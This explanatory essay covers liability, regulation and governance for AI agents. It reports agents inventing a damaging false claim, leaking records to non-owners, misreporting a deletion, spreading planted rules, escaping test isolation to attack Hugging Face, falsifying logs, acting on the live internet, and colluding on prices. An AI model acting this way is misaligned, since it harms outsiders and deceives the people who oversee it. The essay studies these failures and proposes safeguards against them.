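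The party that can most easily prevent a harm differs from one harm to another. The owner is best placed to stop an agent from spending the rent money, because only the owner knows the rent is due, while a disposition produced by training can be corrected only by the developer. A rule that makes one party pay for every harm will give the others too little reason to take care, unless contracts pass some of the cost on to them.

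Companies can also lose customers when their agents misbehave. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that the makers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations, even though the systems are not.

### What the law could take an agent to be

Suppose that in week seven the purchasing agent is bargaining over tea. To get a lower price, it tells three wholesalers by email that their importer's last shipment failed a safety test. No such test took place, and the importer loses $30,000 in orders. The owner knew nothing about the emails.

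In US law, a claim over a false statement about someone's goods usually requires that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The owner did neither, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can know anything in the legal sense. The importer's chances of compensation therefore depend on the agent's legal status.

#### A tool

If the agent is a tool, its acts count as the owner's. US contract law already works much like this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even when no person knows about it at the time. In their comments, the drafters described such a program as a tool and said that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also expected that courts might have to adapt if programs became autonomous.

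In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

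This model works well for promises, but less well for the false safety claim. When someone causes harm with a tool, liability usually depends on whether they used it wrongly. The owner used the agent for ordinary purchasing, perhaps with every sensible precaution, and never chose to say anything about the importer. Courts could make the owner pay anyway, as they do when someone's explosives damage a neighbour's house, but a purchasing agent is much less dangerous than explosives.

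#### An employee

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend this rule to software. He argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that companies can escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms, and that some already automate work partly for this reason. Under his proposal, an algorithm would count as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company substantially controlled it and substantially benefited from it.

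There is a good argument that whoever delegates work should pay for the harm that work causes. Kolt cites Paula Dalley's observation that an enterprise grows when its owner hires agents, which exposes the public to more risk. A shop owner who personally answered 200 emails a day would have less time to deal with the importer's customers.

Diamantis's test is easiest to apply when one company builds, runs and profits from its own software. The shop benefits from its purchasing agent, but the software company controls the harness and the developer controls the model. All three might count as the agent's employer, or a court might find that none has enough control. The importer would also have to show that the "employee" committed a wrong, which for this kind of claim depends on what the agent knew.

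#### A risky agent without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI agents lack human-like intentions, so rules that depend on intention could leave the people behind the agents immune from liability. They would avoid the question of what the agent knew by using objective standards, such as reasonable care, or a presumption that actors intend the foreseeable results of what they do. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the agent would have to meet these standards.

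The importer could then win by showing that reasonable care would have stopped the emails. For example, the software company could have made the agent cite a source for any claim about safety.

Reasonable behavior is hard to define for an AI agent. Courts know roughly how a careful buyer behaves because they have seen many buyers, but AI agents make different mistakes. The shop's agent might compare 500 prices correctly and then invent a safety test, which very few human buyers would do. A court that looks only at those three emails would find the agent well below the human standard, even though over a year's work it may have caused less harm than a person would have.

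#### A corporation

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with corporations and other groups in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A company can pursue goals that no single member holds, and it can legally own property, sign contracts and be made to pay damages. List tentatively argues that AI systems could, under certain conditions, bear responsibility themselves and hold a limited form of legal personhood. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers built them to function as moral agents, some arrangement transferred liability to others, or both.

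Corporations, like AI agents, can't go to prison, as Lawrence Solum pointed out in an early article on legal personhood for AI that Kolt cites. But a penalty on a company works because it affects people. A fine costs the shareholders money, and a director may lose their job over it.

A purchasing agent that was its own legal person would have no shareholders or directors. If the owner gave it $5,000 and the importer could sue only the agent, the importer would recover $5,000 of the $30,000, and the owner would have little reason to prevent the next false email. Compulsory insurance would solve much of this problem, especially if insurers charged careless owners more. Insurance would be one way to transfer liability, as List suggests, but it would work just as well if the agent were not a legal person.

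#### An actor with legal duties

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them personhood or rights. Developers would design agents to serve their principals only within the law and to refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so laws no longer need to be translated into code one by one, as earlier scholars imagined. They are most concerned with high-stakes uses, especially in government.

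Their approach suits AI agents because it relies on design rather than fear of punishment. But if nobody can enforce a duty against the agent, the duty in practice falls on its developer. Design is also unreliable, as the scope failures of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Even an agent that refused to lie might send the emails about the tea if it had invented the safety test and treated it as fact.

The importer would do best if courts combined Diamantis's model with the objective standards of Ayres and Balkin. Someone with assets would then have to pay, and the importer wouldn't have to prove what a program knew. Law-following design could prevent some of these cases and works with either approach. Legal personhood would help the least, because without insurance it may leave the importer worse off.

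### "Synthetic employees" in banking

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, compared agents to employees and then dropped the comparison. The June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contained 12 non-binding practices for banks and other financial firms, though the FSB "strongly encouraged" directors and senior managers to refer to them. The draft's list of steps that firms take to oversee agents ended with adapting human-resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

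The phrase concerned management rather than liability. Under the same list, firms were to give each agent an identifier, define which actions need human approval, require two people to authorise payments above a certain value, and check whether reviewers were approving everything without changes. The FSB stated that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

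The final text, published on 15 October, omits the phrase. According to CNA, which carried a Reuters report, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Firms should also set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among firms, and the distinct risks of the technology.

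PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final text, that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. This seriously weakens the comparison with employees. Probation, references and annual reviews are useful because a person who was careful in March will probably be careful in June. If a bank gave an agent an excellent review on Friday and connected it to a new payment system on Monday, the review would be a much weaker guide to its behavior.

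Some controls used for employees also work for agents. A bank can give an agent its own login, let it see only the records it needs, and cancel its access when it stops work. These controls limit what an employee can do, regardless of the employee's character. Comparing agents to employees is misleading when a manager relies on an employee's common sense to fill a gap in the instructions. Requiring the agent to ask for approval in certain kinds of cases partly fills that gap, but only if somebody anticipated them.

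In its response to the June draft, the consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the section on human oversight covered only how a firm monitors its own agents, and not what happens when an agent's action affects a customer's payment rights. A bank could follow every internal practice in the draft and still not know whether it owed a customer a refund. The consultancy recommended adding liability to outsiders for unauthorised agent actions as a separate category of risk.

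### What British regulators expect

The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) say that existing law already covers agents. They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how current rules apply to personal AI agents. According to Poultney (2026), its main message for business is that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for how they use them and for complying with the law.

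In November, the regulators turned their attention to particular companies and products. On the 16th, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter, in which the DRCF complains that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. Muse can make purchases, chase refunds and renew car insurance, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times since its US launch in September. Three of the regulators issued statements that day:

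| Regulator | Position on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| FCA | A firm that calls itself a technology provider still needs to follow financial regulation if its agent gives financial advice or provides payment services |
| CMA | Consumer law applies to AI products, and Meta has made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator |
| ICO | Any organisation that develops or deploys agents must comply with data-protection law, and Meta will take part in a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme |

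CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports the FCA's position, LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports the CMA's, and the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) sets out the third.

All three regulators look at what an agent does, so a firm's duties can change after launch. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. If an update lets it recommend loans, its provider may become a credit broker and need authorisation. An agent that gains access to a user's inbox may start processing personal data about people who have never used it. Legal 500 therefore advises companies to specify in their contracts which updates require advance notice, testing or approval.

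The law remains unclear in places. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) acknowledges that agents raise new questions, for example about permissions that change as the agent works. Malcolm expects the regulator to publish guidance in spring 2027. Loosemore knows of no senior person in government who has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, a gap that falls outside the regulators' main concerns. An agent's mistake in someone's benefits claim may be harder to put right than a bad purchase.

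These statements should deter some harm, because companies like Meta can change their products and have money and reputations to lose. But a regulator's fine usually goes to the state and doesn't compensate the customer. On the day Muse launched, the FCA advised people who use AI agents to find out what protections, if any, they would have if something went wrong.

### Where liability is missing

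*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) singles out AI model developers as the parties whose legal liability still has essential gaps. The tea importer would face several obstacles in trying to claim against a developer.

The importer has no contract with the developer. The shop owner probably has one only with the software company, and standard software terms often limit damages to the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the agent costs $50 a month, the limit is $600. If the importer won $30,000 from the owner, the owner could lose $29,400 of it even if the fault was in the model.

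Product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay, without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But it compensates only individuals, and only for harm such as injury, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data, so it would not cover a company's lost orders. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

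Under any of these rules, the importer would have trouble proving its case, because the software company or the developer would hold much of the evidence about what the owner asked for, what the agent did and which safeguards were running. Kolt considers such records especially important for establishing causation. The agent's log may contain most of this evidence, but the importer may have no right to see it. Legal 500 recommends that contracts specify which records each party can access and who pays if an agent exceeds its permissions. Large retailers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the supplier's terms, and the importer isn't a party to the contract.

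Payments raise a similar difficulty for consumers. British banks must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. Suppose a customer gives an agent access to a bank account to buy a £40 kettle, and it buys a £400 coffee machine. The bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent, and the customer could argue that they never authorised that purchase. If the shop delivered what the agent ordered, it has no obvious reason to pay either.

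### The responsibility gap

People want more from responsibility than money. An importer who receives $30,000 from an insurer may still want someone to explain what happened and admit that it was wrong.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be no one who can be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

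The gap is probably narrower than this suggests, because people can be at fault for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame if it bites one. Similarly, a software company that knew its agent sometimes invented facts, and still let it email suppliers unchecked, can't excuse itself by saying nobody could have predicted the email about the tea.

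An agent can cause harm even when everyone took reasonable care. Baum and colleagues apply the idea of strict answerability to these cases, which one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed in earlier work. A person is answerable if they owe others a response, such as an explanation or an apology. They are strictly answerable if they owe this response without having been at fault, much as strict liability in law can require someone to pay without fault.

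On this view, the shop owner owes the importer an answer because the agent was acting on the owner's behalf. The owner doesn't have to accept blame, but should find out what happened, tell the importer and the three wholesalers the truth, and change the agent's instructions. A written mandate would help, since it shows what the owner asked for and which limits they set. An insurer can pay the importer but can't meet the owner's other obligations.

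Strict answerability doesn't require the owner to have foreseen the email, so Matthias's argument doesn't refute it. But it answers a somewhat different question, because Matthias asked who is to blame and Baum and colleagues say who must respond. It won't satisfy people who want someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher has called the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a retribution gap.

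A more practical worry is that the duty to answer may fall on whoever is nearest to the agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A shop owner who rents an agent can explain why they used it and what they told it to do, but not why the model made up a safety test. If only the owner has to answer, by law or custom, the people who could correct the model never have to explain what it did.

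The duty to answer for an agent should be divided according to what each party can explain and change. The owner can answer for the agent's mandate, the software company for the checks and the log, and the developer for the model's behaviour. Dividing the duty is harder when agents with different owners cause harm together and no one company's records show how it happened.

OpenAI's response to the Medicare incident is one example of a developer answering for an agent. The company described what the agent had done and apologised, although there is no public sign that anyone there told the agent to enter the portal. But Services Australia couldn't have asked for an explanation before OpenAI emailed, because it didn't know about the incident.

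## Many agents with different owners in one environment

Suppose two importers supply all the tea in the shop's region, and each has an AI agent that handles its sales and is told to earn as much as possible. The shop's purchasing agent buys from whichever importer is cheaper. Even if all three agents do exactly what their owners asked, the shop may pay much more for tea than it would if the importers competed. The shop owner can't fix this by correcting the purchasing agent, because the price depends on how the two selling agents respond to each other.

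### Two sellers who never make an agreement

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this kind of market in 1838. Each seller decides how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Let the price of a case in dollars be

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the number of cases the importers sell each day, and let each case cost them $10. If one importer sells q₂ cases, the other earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ by selling q₁, which is highest when

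q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2

When both importers choose this way, each sells 30 cases, the price is $40 and each earns $900 a day. Neither can earn more by changing only its own sales, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. But both would earn more if they sold 45 cases in total.

| | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | 30 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
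| Both hold back | 22.5 | 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 | $1,012.50 |
| B holds back, A doesn't | 33.75 | 22.5 | $43.75 | $1,139 | $759 |

Holding back is hard to keep up because, as the last row shows, A can earn about $127 extra in a day by selling more. But if B then permanently goes back to competing, A earns $112.50 less on every later day. Holding back is better for A as long as the chance of trading again the next day is above about 53%, which it nearly always is for established importers.

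Agents told only to earn more could learn by trial and error to raise prices by selling less. One sells a little less, the other sees the price rise and does the same, and both earn more. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. Later work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that some of these results came from programs that hadn't explored their options well enough, rather than from sophisticated coordination, though buyers pay the higher price in either case.

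In this example, holding back costs the buyers $787.50 a day and gains the importers $225. The other $562.50 is the value of sales that no longer happen. Each importer has control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it set a goal and achieved it. The buyers have lost control of what they pay, although no agent disobeyed anyone. Competition law mainly forbids agreements to fix prices or limit output, and if the two agents only watched the market, there may be no agreement to find.

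### A written ban and an enforced rule

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop language models from behaving like the two importers. In each run, two models managed competing firms that made the same two products. Each round, the models saw recent prices, quantities and profits, then chose how much of each product to make. They couldn't send each other messages. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, models in this position divided the market, with each firm taking over the product it could make more cheaply.

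The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the models had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the public market data against fixed thresholds and penalised firms that crossed them. Penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension for several rounds. A firm that changed its behaviour could return to good standing.

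Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. The researchers compared both with what competing firms would have done.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

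The written ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied between models. With two copies of Grok-4 Fast, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the enforced rules didn't work merely by being announced. A fine could affect these agents because they were instructed to maximise profit and the fine reduced it, which is the condition that Lemley and Casey set for penalising a robot. In the tea market, a 35% fine on a day's $1,012.50 is about $354. Holding back gains each importer $112.50 a day, so the fine would deter them only if it were imposed on at least 32% of the days when they held back.

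Buyers might not benefit as much as the scores suggest. The thresholds that triggered penalties used the same measures of specialisation and dominance as the score, so a firm could improve its score by staying just under them. The drop in profit isn't clear evidence that buyers gained, because fines were deducted from profit. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice about their status every round, which may have had some effect by itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real trade.

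### When agents buy from agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a larger market, with agents acting for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were invented restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers measured what customers gained as the value of a fully met request minus the price paid.

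When the search function showed only the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search function, most models did worse as they received more results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

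The agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Where they accepted the first offer 60% of the time, they accepted the third 13.3% of the time. A tea wholesaler selling to these agents could win 600 of 1,000 orders by answering first but only 133 by answering third, so it would have good reason to spend money on a faster agent instead of better tea.

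Taking the first offer harms a customer only when a better one is still on its way. Bansal and colleagues think this habit may partly explain why longer lists made the results worse. They attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the agents, not to conflicting interests. A shop owner could therefore avoid some of the harm alone by telling the agent to wait for three offers. A marketplace could do so for everyone by holding all offers for a minute and releasing them together.

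The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently. Some of the 2025 models already resisted manipulation well. When businesses invented awards or planted false instructions in their descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while several other models sent much of their customers' money to the dishonest businesses.

### Requests from people who aren't the owner

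The purchasing agent also has to handle requests from other people. A supplier may reasonably ask when the shop can accept a delivery, but shouldn't learn what other suppliers charge. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) studied how agents handle such requests. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software whose users Shi and DiFranzo studied, and gave them email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

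The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to that researcher. When a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret, the agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect it and reported that it had deleted the message, which was still in the mailbox. A non-owner asked two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days at their owner's expense.

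Other attempts failed because agents refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored messages. One agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being asked. But contact between agents also spread mistakes. An outsider planted a set of rules in one agent's memory, and that agent passed them on to another.

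Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and didn't estimate how often they do. The agents were early prototypes with very broad access to their own computers, and a careful company would give a purchasing agent much less. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' lack of a reliable account of whom they served, whom they were only talking to and what they owed each. This explanation applies beyond the prototypes, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a supplier's email as text in the same input, and a sentence naming the owner doesn't prove who wrote the next message.

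Refusing every outsider would solve the problem, but the purchasing agent can't buy anything without answering suppliers. Some other part of the system has to check who is asking and limit what they can get.

### Two incidents that reached outsiders

Hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had managed to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

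The agents divided up the work, and one handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. According to METR, the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent alone therefore gives a poor idea of what many copies could do together.

This case shows that a developer's agents can act together without the developer arranging it, and can harm an organisation that delegated nothing to them. It doesn't show what happens when owners' interests conflict, because all of these agents had the same owner. METR's investigation was also limited because it relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and because a small part of the activity was missing from its data. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated,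 agents had falsified small parts of the record, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't change them.

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against people outside it. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test involved seven models and that the agents hadn't broken out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

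According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents' attempts failed and the institute knew of no real harm. The institute was unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had lasted from 25 to 28 July. Some agents also left accounts and materials that later agents could have used, so ending a run didn't remove everything it had added to the shared environment.

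The people the agents targeted hadn't agreed to anything, and they couldn't have set a mandate or pressed a stop button. Their protection depended on AISI and on whatever checks the websites they used had.

### Building rules into the environment

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose building more such checks into the places where agents interact. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that influence how agents interact with their surroundings. HTTPS, which lets a browser check which website it has reached, is a familiar comparison. They give agent infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to agents or to the people behind them, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

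To attribute each order to an owner, a wholesale marketplace could check which business is behind each agent and then issue the agent an identifier. The agent's software would digitally sign every order, and the wholesaler's computer would verify the signature. A stranger who only claimed to write for the shop would fail the check. The marketplace could keep the owner's name private and release it only in a dispute.

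Access rules determine what an identified agent may do. A supplier's agent might be able to quote prices and propose delivery dates but not to request the shop's correspondence. Stock-market rules similarly require brokers to block orders above a preset limit. Access rules are limited by the categories they use, since a genuine supplier can still ask an innocent-looking question whose answer reveals too much.

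Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. If 200 shops each have an agent that sends a wholesaler 50 requests for quotes a day, the wholesaler receives 10,000. Each shop gains a little from one more request, but all of them lose if the wholesaler stops reading its messages. A limit of ten a day for each shop would reduce the total to 2,000. The marketplace would have to count requests by owner, since a shop with a limit of ten per agent could start five agents and still send 50 requests.

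A dispute procedure deals with harm that the other controls fail to prevent. Suppose the purchasing agent makes its false claim about the importer's safety test inside such a marketplace. The importer could file a complaint, and the shop would have two days to produce the test. If it couldn't, the marketplace would send a correction to the three wholesalers who received the claim. Who pays for the lost orders is a question of liability, but a quick correction would probably reduce their number.

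None of these measures would stop the two tea importers from holding back. Both are properly registered, neither sends too many messages, and buyers don't complain because they can't see what tea would have cost under competition. Stopping them requires watching the whole market, as the program in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment did.

The marketplace's operator may be the wrong party for that job. If it takes 5% of every sale, it earns $120 a day when the importers compete and sell 60 cases at $40, and $123.75 when they hold back and sell 45 cases at $55. Because it earns slightly more when they hold back, it has no reason to look for the problem. A competition authority would be a better choice, provided it could see the data.

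### What shared pastures suggest

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed such a resource for centuries under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Many economists had expected users to ruin a shared resource unless the state took it over or someone divided it into private property.

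Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. A marketplace where agents trade could apply them to its limit on requests.

| Principle | In the marketplace |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register shows which businesses may send agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits are higher for fish than for tea, because fish prices change daily |
| Users can help change the rules | Shops and wholesalers review the limits each year |
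| Monitors who answer to the users | An auditor whom the members appoint checks the message counts |
| Sanctions that start small | A warning comes first, then a day's pause, then exclusion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Members get a decision within two days |
| Freedom to make rules | The government accepts the marketplace's own limits |
| Layers for larger systems | Several marketplaces agree on common rules for identifiers |

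The study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues supports part of this list, since their enforcement program also started with a warning and moved to heavier penalties. They wrote its rules in a format that Ostrom devised with Sue Crawford. Each rule states whom it applies to, what they must or mustn't do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. The written ban had no enforced penalty, so it was closer to what Crawford and Ostrom called a norm.

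Ostrom's principles can also help a group cooperate at other people's expense. Two importers that hold back their sales are acting much like villagers who limit their cows, and a cartel that knew its members, watched their output and punished cheating with graduated penalties would satisfy most of the principles. But while the villagers preserve grass for everyone who depends on it, the importers make buyers who have no say pay more. Buyers and affected outsiders need a part in writing a marketplace's rules, because a marketplace that let only sellers write them could become a well-run cartel.

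#### When members can be copied

Several of Ostrom's principles are weaker here than in Törbel because the shop owner can start a hundred copies of the purchasing agent in a few minutes, while the village's population couldn't grow that quickly.

Exclusion is a serious penalty only if returning is expensive. Suppose breaking the message limit gains a shop $5 and the marketplace catches one breach in five. Exclusion must then cost the shop more than $25 to deter it, but the shop can return with a new email account for free. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that cheap new identities force an online community to distrust newcomers or make them pay to enter. A $500 deposit would deter small breaches, but it would also keep out some honest new shops.

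Voting has a related weakness. If every agent had a vote on the rules, an owner with a hundred copies would outvote fifty neighbours.

The marketplace could solve much of this by counting each owner as one member, however many agents the owner runs. Törbel's rule worked like this because it tied each household's cows to its winter feed, which was hard to fake. A business can register under a second name, but that takes longer than copying an agent and leaves a record of the people behind it.

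Neighbours' monitoring of one another would be harder to replace. Villagers observe independently and have their own motives, whereas the agents of two competing shops may run on the same model and miss the same problem. In Shapira and colleagues' study, two agents received an impostor's email and both rejected it, but they relied on the same weak check and treated their agreement as extra evidence.

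#### When nobody knows who belongs

Ostrom's communities mostly knew who their members were and expected to deal with them for years. A wholesale marketplace can come close to this by keeping a register, but the purchasing agent does much of its work by email or on the open web, where no one can expel agents because no one admitted them in the first place.

It is also unclear what counts as a member. An agent may exist for ten minutes, or keep its name while an update changes how it behaves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list changing identities among the unsolved problems in preventing collusion. An agent's owner, the software company and the model's developer also all influence what it does. Ostrom's principles are therefore a useful guide for a marketplace with registered owners, but a poor one for the open internet, where AISI's agents approached strangers.

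### Losing influence little by little

The two importers raise the price of one product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a similar process could spread across whole societies. As people hand more decisions and work to AI, they could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover or hostile system. The paper argues that this could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even if no single advance in AI is dramatic.

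The argument starts with why institutions serve people now. Institutions respond to people's votes and purchases, but they also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs people's work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies that rely on AI may also become rich enough to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

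Through a series of sensible choices, a town could lose the ability to trade without purchasing agents, even though each shop owner keeps control of their own. Suppose shops with agents can sell tea for 3% less. An owner who prefers to buy in person has to accept fewer customers or get an agent too. Once nearly every shop has one, wholesalers dismiss the staff who answered the phone. Any owner could still switch off their agent, but there would be no one to call.

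Critics have questioned several steps in this scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines its mechanisms and those of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and customers with money to spend. If institutions decayed badly or many customers lost their incomes, progress might stall. A stall wouldn't necessarily give people their influence back, because they would still have to relearn any skills they had lost, such as how to buy tea.

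Another objection follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's point that companies have a commercial reason to keep AI under control. That reason should lead companies to prevent mistakes that cost them money, but it gives much less protection against harm to others. The two importers, for instance, earn more when their agents hold back.

Agents could also give people more influence. The shop's agent could compare tea prices across regions, notice that local prices are suspiciously high and draft a complaint to the competition authority. Forty shops could have their agents negotiate together. Whether this would work depends on who has the better agents and whether the authority acts. An importer with more money can probably buy more computing power than forty small shops, even though it has only one vote in an election.

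The experiments with agents can't show which of these views is right. Shapira and colleagues' study lasted two weeks, and in Bansal and colleagues' market neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier trades. Gradual disempowerment would take years and involve people changing their jobs, skills and laws. Researchers could start by counting each year how many shops in a region still have someone who can do the buying without an agent.
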